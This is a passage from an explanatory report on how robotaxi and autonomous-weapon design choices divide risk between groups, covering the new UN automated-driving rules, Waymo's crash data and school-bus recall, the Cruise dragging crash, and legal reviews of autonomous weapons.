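A random sample alone would not be enough. If 20 of the 200 entries lack proper evidence, a random sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one of them. If only two do, the chance is 19%, and one of those two could be the braking threshold.

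The register entry for the braking threshold assumes that 0.2% of false hard brakings injure an occupant, and the company has promised to reconsider the decision if the rate exceeds 0.3%. Suppose the service records show 12 injuries from 3,000 false hard brakings, or 0.4%. At the assumed rate, the expected number is six and the chance of 12 or more is only about 2%, so the assumed rate is probably too low. The auditor then finds out who saw these figures and when. If an analyst reported them in March and nobody has reopened the entry by September, the company isn't using its register. When it reopens the entry, the company could reconsider the extra sensor it rejected instead of choosing the less sensitive setting.

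### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 come in two versions because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that regulations under this agreement are binding once a country applies them, and that participating countries recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada, and is a template that each country can choose to put into its own law. Both versions cover systems at SAE Level 3 and above.

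Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. The treaty has 62 members, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so blocking the regulation would take 13 objections. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the members voted in June, all in favour. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the six-month objection period makes that impossible for Regulation 185.

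Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, describes five main duties for manufacturers. The last column of the table shows how an auditor could use each one.

| Element | The manufacturer's duty | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system (SMS) | Manage safety from development to service, with periodic independent audits, both internal and external | Shows who makes decisions and whether objections reach them |
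| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk | Shows which risks the company accepted and why |
| Credible testing | Combine simulation, track and road tests, and understand the simulation's limits | Shows which people the tests included |
| In-service monitoring | Investigate and report safety-relevant events, and update the list of hazards | Shows which assumptions proved wrong |
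| Data recording | Store safety data in a standard format, protected from tampering | Helps to reconstruct what the car did before a crash |

Authorities can also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The draft also sets general requirements for driving. For example, the system must not cause a collision, and if it cannot avoid one, it must try to make it less severe. Uber's rule against braking hard just to lessen a crash would have been difficult to defend under the second requirement. But Sidley points out that the draft contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

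The adopted text of Regulation 185, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as a main document and a set of amendments, does not appear to require manufacturers to show who bears the residual risk. Sidley describes a single test in the draft, whether the residual risk is below an "unreasonable" level, and mentions no separate test for people outside the vehicle. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, listed the draft's main provisions in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and none of them concerns the distribution of risk. The final changes to Regulation 185 mostly corrected wording and numbering but also affected the fallback and data-recording requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore probably comply by showing an acceptable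 total risk, even if pedestrians faced a higher risk, unless the approval authority asked for more.

The rules do distinguish between road users for other purposes. One annex lists typical behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user", and some delegates questioned whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The working party agreed to return to the question in July. The definition matters because it can determine whose injuries a manufacturer has to consider.

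Results by group may be easiest to add to an official guidance document, which is partly meant to advise manufacturers on what evidence to provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. Guidance has less legal force than the regulation itself, but it would at least give approval authorities in different countries a common reason to ask for the figures.

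### China, the UK, the United States and the EU

The table shows where the main laws stood in early December 2026.

| Law or practice | Status | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted; due in force in January 2027 | Government approval | Monitoring and reporting |
| China's national rules | Due to apply from July 2027 | The UN draft's approach, with more detail | The same |
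| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Enacted in 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Government authorisation | Monitoring, investigation and possible suspension |
| US federal practice | In force; new guidance and legislation proposed | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 | Government approval | Monitoring and reporting |
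| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Enacted; due to apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management and documentation | Monitoring and incident reports |

China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Detailed provisions make it easier for an auditor to determine whether a manufacturer has complied, but they help pedestrians only if some of them address pedestrian safety.

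Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, the government authorises self-driving vehicles and holds a specific company responsible for how each one drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The second aim concerns total safety, but the first raises the same question as the UN benchmark of whether to compare each group separately. For auditors, the most useful part of the Act may be that it makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame. Trials of passenger services come before the full scheme. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), said in June that he expected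 the first trials later that year.

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet general safety standards, and NHTSA mostly intervenes once the vehicles are on the road. Under the 1998 agreement, the government is expected to consider adopting the UN text and explain in writing if it can't, but Sidley thinks it will almost certainly not put the text into US regulations. NHTSA is instead preparing voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on topics such as safety cases and remote assistance, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

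Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's powers over automated driving and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to the plan's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". Consumer Reports (2026), which tests products and campaigns for consumers, also wants states and cities to keep their powers, because local officials oversee how the cars behave around school zones and emergency crews. These officials are often the first to hear about a danger to a particular group.

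American regulators have one advantage over European ones, because NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The agency sought to reinstate its official clearance to collect this information, with changes, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, complains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that the EU has no central agency to monitor such crashes and is "driving blind" by comparison.

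On paper, EU law comes closest to addressing who bears the risk. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on fully automated vehicles, suggests a possible limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. If 10,000 robotaxis each drove ten hours a day, that would allow about 3.7 deaths a year. The limit doesn't distinguish between passengers and pedestrians, but the regulation forbids subordinating the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of people inside. It also requires manufacturers to take the vulnerability of road users into account when there is a risk of collision. An auditor could use these clauses to challenge a braking threshold that favours passengers. However, they appear among the rules for emergencies and include no measure of what counts as subordination.

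The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a decision register. Developers of high-risk AI systems must document their main design choices, with the reasons, assumptions and trade-offs behind them. They must judge the residual risk acceptable and consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. These duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU laws, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products such as lifts. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027. It is now in force, according to a headline from ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for transport technology.

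### Who sets the standard

As Japan's delegate explained to the UN forum, the new rules rely more on the SMS, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. No list of tests can cover everything that happens on a street, and a company can tune its software to pass any list it has seen. A rule that specified a sensor might also keep a better one off the market. Khastgir considers the safety case and continuous learning from deployment the rules' key features. AAMVA (2026), which represents the American officials who license drivers and register vehicles, told NHTSA that it preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American carmakers' association, agreed in its own comments to NHTSA and also defended self-certification.

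The case against flexible rules is that developers end up setting their own standard. The manufacturer writes the claims, decides how much risk is reasonable and gathers the evidence. Guidance proposed at UNECE would also let it define, in its own way, the competent and careful driver its system is compared with, provided that it explains its approach, accounts for national differences and selects any reference data appropriately. Consumer Reports argues that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. It fears that in the United States, where no authority approves cars before sale, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA supports the rules but regards them as a beginning, with their real test still to come on the road.

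Industry may also have too much influence over how regulators interpret flexible rules. In *Car industry piling on the pressure*, the campaign group ETSC complained that industry representatives heavily influenced the group drafting a related regulation on driver assistance, and that few government officials attended. This is only one group's account of a different regulation, but the same problem could arise in the workshop on implementing the new rules. Government delegates chair the workshop, but its two secretaries come from an association of testing companies and the international carmakers' association.

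Fixed tests would not automatically protect pedestrians either, because whom they protect depends on which tests are chosen. When the EU was drafting rules for automated vehicles, ETSC objected that the proposed tests focused on how the car behaved around other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns.

A better compromise would be to let manufacturers choose their technology, including the sensors and braking threshold, but standardise what they report. Every safety case could give the expected injuries to each group over the same distance and compare them with the same baseline, and an auditor chosen by the regulator could check the figures. A company could still argue for the less sensitive setting, but it would have to explain to the approval authority why six more pedestrians should be injured than with human drivers.

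## Checking the design's assumptions in service

Once a robotaxi is in service, its developer can compare the design's assumptions with what happens on the street. The new UN rules will require some monitoring, but crash counts alone can take years to show that one group is worse off.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator lets a company measure whether a design assumption holds. It consists of a signal from the vehicles in service, a limit for that signal, and a response that the company commits to in advance. Staff can explain away every bad month if there is no limit, and even with one, they can watch the signal breach it for years if the company hasn't committed to a response.

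Suppose a car drives itself on motorways and alerts the driver when it nears roadworks. Its designers assume that 99% of drivers take over within 10 seconds. The time until the driver is watching the road and steering steadily is a better test of this assumption than the time until they touch the wheel. Touching the wheel is the easiest to record, but a driver can do it without knowing what is happening ahead. Since drivers can take around 35 seconds to steer steadily again, the better test might show that the assumption was never realistic.

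The limit needs some room for chance. If the car makes 800 requests a month and drivers respond late to 1% of them on average, the company should expect about eight late takeovers a month, but it will see more than eight in about two months out of five. It could instead act only when it counts 13 or more in a month. It would then act in about 6% of months if the average rate is 1%, and in about 81% if the rate is 2%.

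The company could respond by alerting drivers earlier and making the car slow down while it waits. If the next 800 requests also exceed the limit, the company could switch the system off near roadworks. It should also check night drives and long drives separately, because an average could hide a group of tired drivers, and the road workers ahead of them bear much of the risk.

| Design assumption | Signal | Limit | Response |
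|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers take over within 10 seconds | Time until the driver is watching the road and steering steadily | 13 late takeovers in 800 | Earlier alerts, then no use near roadworks |
| The car recognises a child within 0.3 seconds | Delay between the child's appearance in a recording and the car's recognition | 5% of children recognised late | A lower speed beside parked cars |
| The car waits behind a stopped school bus | Buses passed illegally, out of all stopped buses met | One | No driving at school-run times until engineers find the cause |

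For the second row, the car's own log will make its detector look better than it is, because the log omits any child the detector missed. To find those children, someone has to review a sample of the raw recordings or run a slower, more accurate detector over them.

### How far a fleet must drive

Suppose human drivers injure people at a known rate *b* and a new car injures them at a rate *r*. The company wants a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in the direction it is looking for. The distance it needs is approximately

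$$\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{b} + 0.84\sqrt{r}}{r - b}\right)^2$$

Vehicles with the less sensitive braking setting from the earlier example injure fewer people overall than human drivers do, but more pedestrians. With rates per 100 million kilometres, the formula gives these distances.

| Group | Human drivers | Less sensitive setting | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 25 | 2 | 17 million km |
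| Everyone | 45 | 28 | 83 million km |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 26 | 376 million km |

The company could therefore truthfully announce fewer injuries overall after 83 million kilometres, but it would probably need more than four times that distance to show that pedestrians were worse off. By then, its cars would have injured about 23 more pedestrians than human drivers would have.

The company can detect a rise in risk sooner by tracking a warning sign that occurs more often than injuries. If the car comes dangerously close to pedestrians 100 times as often as it injures them, and these close calls also rise by 30%, the company needs only about 3.8 million kilometres to detect the rise. But a car could have more close calls at walking pace and still injure fewer people, so as injury data accumulate, the company should check whether close calls predict injuries.

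Death rates take far longer to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles.

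Companies usually begin with a small fleet and expand if nothing alarming happens, a practice described in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025). This limits the harm a bad design can do, but companies must decide whether to expand when crash data provide the least evidence about rare harms, so they have to rely mainly on safety performance indicators.

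### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human benchmark uses police reports from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. A crash counts if it injures anyone, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.

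| Injury crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All | About 1,023 | About 182 | −82% |

Critics, including the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, have questioned this comparison. One problem is that robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), about 28% of serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. For driverless crashes with passengers in the car, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

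However, this problem hardly affects the figures for people outside the car, because a lack of passengers doesn't protect pedestrians. The Verge Today reports that Waymo makes a similar point in reply to its critics, saying that even a car that was always empty could injure people around it.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

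Over that distance, the study could not show whether Waymo's cars have fewer crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers do. Waymo's cars had one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, while human drivers would have had about four and two or three, respectively. The plausible range runs from 97% fewer crashes than human drivers to 69% more for pedestrians, and from 62% fewer to more than three times as many for cyclists.

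Waymo's larger data set narrows these ranges, but its results depend on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's benchmark is 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, about four times the rate of pedestrian crashes that Teoh and colleagues found in police records. They used whole urban areas, which include suburbs where fewer people walk, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. At their rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, still more than three times Waymo's seven. Human drivers would have had about 14 cyclist crashes, compared with Waymo's nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

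On the streets where they operate, Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, and probably fewer cyclists. Sudden braking could endanger people in the cars behind, but they also seem to be no worse off. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, although the plausible range just includes no difference.

These results cover a lot of driving, but Waymo's published table doesn't separate children from adults. It also combines all the software releases so far, so it is weak evidence about the newest one. A release that drove 5% of the miles and injured pedestrians at four times the usual rate would have added only about one crash to the seven. Waymo says it relies on its safety case to judge new releases and hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths on their own. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in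 the data drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

Other companies' records are harder to judge because they don't publish their mileage in enough detail. IIHS president David Harkey warns in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

Crash counts also leave out danger that ends without a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found that robotaxis had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists and disrupted emergency services. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car, so it leaves out a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus and narrowly misses a child.

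### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may cross the road. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off.

The school district in Austin had also recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses between the start of the school year and late November, according to The Robot Report. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo car was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had told the district that software updates would solve the problem. On 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that they would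 obey the law. Waymo "disagreed", a district official said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Waymo finished installing an update across its fleet on 17 November. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* reports that by 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation from the district. A few days later, it announced a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) says that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), but its remedy was the update Waymo had already installed.

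The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin district had counted 24, the latest on 12 January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not concluded that the fix failed.

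Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". That is encouraging if the record is complete. At its autumn 2025 rate of about 1.4 citations a week, the Austin district alone would have issued more than 20 during the school weeks between March and November 2026. But the reply also suggests that whatever solved the problem came after the November 2025 update. Citations are also an incomplete measure, because someone has to see or film the car, and no citations are issued during the summer holidays.

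Outsiders can't check much of this. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, but the cars exposed children to a danger that the law specifically requires drivers to prevent.

### Evidence for accepting a fix

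The Austin counts show why a few weeks with fewer violations are weak evidence that an update worked. The district recorded 20 violations in about 14 school weeks before 1 December and four more in the next four and a half, not counting the winter holiday. At the earlier rate, it would have recorded about six in that second period. Even if the update had changed nothing, the chance of four or fewer was roughly one in four.

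Before accepting the fix, NHTSA should have required evidence of five kinds:

1. **The cause.** The fault could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping for it. Waymo should have had to explain what made the car set off again, since a fix that only improves the detection of buses might not address that.
2. **The recorded incidents.** The new software should stop and stay stopped in a replay of every known incident. Engineers should then vary the position of the bus, the traffic, the light and the children's movements.
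3. **A track test.** The car should wait for a real bus with flashing lights and a child-sized dummy that crosses late.
4. **A rate in service.** Waymo should report how many stopped buses its cars met, as well as how many they passed. To show with 95% confidence that a car passes fewer than one bus in 1,000, the fleet has to meet about 3,000 buses without passing any.
5. **A temporary restriction.** Until the fleet has met that many, the cars should avoid streets with school buses at school-run times, or carry a trained driver.

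Under the restriction, cars avoid school buses and so can't collect evidence about them for the fourth item. Cars with a trained driver could collect it instead, as long as the company counts every time the driver has to intervene.

Waymo had a reasonable argument against suspending service. Its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers, who also pass stopped buses, so a suspension that put its passengers into ordinary taxis could cause more injuries than it prevented. But a restriction at certain hours on certain streets would give up only a small part of the overall benefit. It would inconvenience passengers instead of exposing children to extra danger while Waymo found out whether its software worked.

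Waymo's cars may also set off too soon in situations that don't involve school buses. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported two more recalls on 30 November 2026, each covering all 4,488 of Waymo's cars. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. An evaluator should check whether the hand-signal fault and the school-bus fault share a rule about when the car may move again. If they do, fixing one situation at a time could leave the same danger in others, such as when a school crossing guard is directing traffic.

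### Tracing a crash to a design decision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further.

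Cruise explained the second movement in a recall filing the next month. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after that kind of crash instead of staying where it was. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout, but the software failed to track her.

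Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible because it protects the passengers and the people in the cars behind, and keeps the road clear for ambulances. But it endangers anyone lying near or under the car. The rule to pull over therefore rested on the assumption that the car could detect when someone might be there.

An investigator can trace a crash like this to the responsible decisions in four steps.

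The data saved for the investigator must include the raw sensor recordings, the software version, the car's classification of each object and each impact, the paths it considered, and any messages to or from remote staff. The recording has to continue after the first impact, because a recorder that stopped when Cruise's car first came to rest would have missed the dragging.

To reproduce the crash, the investigator runs the original software on the recorded data. If the simulated car doesn't do what the real one did, something is missing, and later results from the simulation aren't reliable.

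**Change one decision at a time.** This shows which choices mattered. For the Cruise crash, the comparisons might look like this.

| Change | What to look for in the replay | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Brake as soon as the other car hits the pedestrian | A lower impact speed, or no impact | The car could have reduced the first injury |
| Classify the impact correctly | The car stays still | The classification error led to the dragging |
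| Track the pedestrian under the car | The car stays still | Better use of an existing camera could have prevented the dragging |
| Stay still after any impact until a person has checked | The car stays still | A simple rule protects her even when the software misjudges the crash |

The last three changes might each prevent the dragging, so naming any one of them as the only cause would be misleading. The best fix depends on how each change could fail. Correcting the classification helps only if the software also classifies the next unusual crash correctly. Staying still works even if the software misclassifies the crash, but it leaves more stopped cars in the road, so the company has to estimate the added risk to people behind them.

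Sometimes no single change has much effect, as with Uber's braking delay and jerk limit in Tempe. The investigator should then try combinations of changes.

Replays become less reliable once the simulated car moves differently from the real one. The cameras didn't record the view from the new position, and other drivers might have reacted to the change. The investigator has to simulate both, so the results are more trustworthy for the first second or two than for a long chain of events.

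The investigator checks the company's records to find out who approved the rule, what alternatives they rejected and which people they thought it would affect. If the decision register lists passengers and following traffic but not people near the wheels, the company overlooked that group. The investigator should then search the fleet's recordings for other times a car moved after hitting something. Most of these cases would probably be harmless, but they would show how often the company had relied on the same assumption without realising it.

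After the crash, a useful safety performance indicator for Cruise would have been the number of times a car moved after a collision before anyone had checked that the area was clear. The limit could have been one, and on reaching it Cruise could have kept every car still after a collision until engineers had reviewed the case.

### What companies disclose

In its first reports to NHTSA, Cruise wrote that another driver had thrown a pedestrian in front of its car, but left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian. A reader might reasonably have blamed the whole accident on the other driver, because the dragging was the part of the crash that pointed to Cruise's design. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports to NHTSA.

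Less serious omissions are common in the federal crash data. Companies fill in some standard fields and write a short account of each crash in their own words. Jang used a language model to read the accounts and compared the results with the standard fields. The accounts didn't mention an injury in at least 7.5% of crashes where the fields recorded one, or an airbag in about 18% of crashes where one had inflated. In 26 cases, the point of contact suggested that the automated car had run into something, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the company's account. Jang attributes this partly to the way companies describe their crashes. Some of the mismatch may be due to errors by the model, but researchers who rely on the written accounts could underestimate how often the automated car runs into something.

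Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the accounts had passages blacked out, and that companies had withheld a few completely. They want NHTSA to limit this, publish one clear record for each crash, and require every company to report its mileage by month and location.

The federal data are also unclear about remote staff. A company can report that a car had a remote operator without saying whether that person was steering it or only giving advice. All the crashes in the study that listed only a remote operator came from Cruise. Waymo also uses remote assistants but reported no operator for its driverless cars. To check an assumption about remote staff, such as how quickly they answer, an evaluator needs the company's own logs.

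The biggest gap is that the federal reports, as Waymo acknowledges, record only the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were injured. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist and one of its passengers is also slightly hurt, the data don't count the two people separately. NHTSA could fix this by asking companies to list each injured person, how badly they were hurt, and whether they were in the robotaxi, in another vehicle, on a bicycle or on foot.

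## Applying the method to weapons and software agents

Parts of the method need changing for weapons, which are meant to do harm, and for software agents, which can do thousands of different jobs for people their developers have never met. A robotaxi, by contrast, does one job in a known area, and nobody intends it to injure anyone. For weapons and software agents, an evaluator still has to find the design decisions and work out whom they endanger.

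### When some of the harm is intended

*Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) compares safety standards for cars with those for military equipment, using the example of a ground-based missile air defence system. The system can cause unintended harm if debris falls on a house or a missile launches by accident. It also causes intended harm when it destroys its target. The attack itself would cause harm if nobody stopped it.

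Car safety engineers assume that less risk is always better. Applying that assumption to the harm a weapon is meant to cause would leave the weapon with no purpose, so Braun and colleagues leave intended harm to military decisions and the laws of war. But those laws also protect enemy soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so an evaluator should list them separately from other enemy soldiers.

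Braun and colleagues would judge the system by comparing the risks with and without it. They admit that the attacker's part of this comparison is extremely hard to calculate, because it depends on what other people will do, perhaps decades after engineers start designing the weapon. The weapon can also attract attacks.

Suppose 100 drones a year attack an army base beside a town, and every two that get through injure one soldier on average. A defensive weapon fires at any object whose confidence score is above a threshold. It destroys every drone it fires at, but debris from every 100 shots injures five people in the town.

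| Per year | No weapon | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones that get through | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| Shots at drones | 0 | 98 | 90 |
| Shots at birds and other harmless objects | 0 | 42 | 10 |
| Soldiers injured | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| Civilians injured | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Total injured | 50 | 8 | 10 |

The low threshold spares four soldiers and injures two more civilians. Both thresholds fail the European expert group's rule that no group may end up worse off, because the town was safe without the weapon. Taken literally, the rule would stop the base from defending itself. The laws of war are more permissive. They forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage, but they set no fixed ratio of civilians harmed to soldiers spared.

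An evaluator can still look for a design that protects one group without endangering the other. Even at the low threshold, 70% of the civilian injuries come from shots at real drones. Moving the launcher so that debris falls on empty land would therefore help the town more than raising the threshold.

Braun and colleagues argue that weighing collateral damage against the benefit of the same interception does not unfairly shift risk between groups. That is convincing when the weapon protects the people living under the debris, but much less convincing here, where it protects the soldiers and the debris falls on the town.

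### Target profiles, thresholds, sensors and time limits

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, according to the UN definition in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Its designers and users decide in advance what it may attack. Four of their choices most affect how risk is divided between their own forces and civilians.

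| Choice | Usually safer for the force | Usually safer for civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Any large vehicle with a hot engine | Tanks of one particular shape |
| Confidence threshold | Low | High |
| Sensor | Works from far away, in smoke and at night | Shows enough detail to tell a bus from a troop carrier |
| Time limit | Hours | Minutes |

A target profile describes a target in terms that the weapon's sensors can measure. A radar can measure a lorry's size and speed, but it can't detect the red cross painted on its side. If the only sensor is a radar, no threshold will distinguish ambulances from military lorries of the same size and speed. A camera might distinguish them, but soldiers may have to go closer to the enemy to use it. An evaluator should therefore examine the profile and the sensor together.

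The time limit matters because a commander's knowledge of an area goes out of date. Suppose a commander checks that a road has no civilian lorries on it and launches a weapon to search for military ones. Civilian lorries that match the profile arrive at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/10}$$

This is 5% for a half-hour search and 45% for a six-hour one. The longer search is also more likely to find the enemy lorry carrying shells to the front, so a short limit leaves the commander's own soldiers in more danger.

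### Legal reviews and later software changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. A state that takes this duty seriously starts its review while the design is still easy to change and repeats it before buying or using the weapon. The treaty doesn't require states to publish the results.

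Reviewers of an ordinary rifle can mostly leave the choice of target to the soldier who fires it. With an autonomous weapon, engineers have already made part of that choice by setting the profile and threshold. The reviewers therefore need test results for those settings, and they need to know where and when commanders may use the weapon.

Software updates can undermine the review. Suppose lawyers approve a weapon that fires only above a confidence score of 95%, and an update lowers the threshold to 80%. The weapon looks the same, but the test results behind the approval no longer apply. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists weapons that a state modifies after approval among those that need review. Reviewing every minor update in full would be impractical, so lawyers and engineers should agree beforehand which changes reopen the review.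 These should at least include a new profile or sensor, a lower threshold and a longer time limit. If a weapon keeps learning in service, its behaviour can change without any update, and the reviewers have no fixed version to approve.

The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (current version January 2023), requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work and test any new operating state. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

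The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden attacks. The weapon in the example might therefore not need this extra review, even though its threshold affects everyone in the town.

Braun and colleagues point out that under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, the authority buying a weapon accepts its residual risk. That authority at least belongs to the same organisation as the soldiers, but civilians near the launcher have no such connection to it. In Hansson's terms, they are exposed to the risk without deciding on it.

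Any testing policy also depends on having enough testers. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to reduce its independent operational testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader.

### The UN talks of November 2026

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The states ended their review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that they instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

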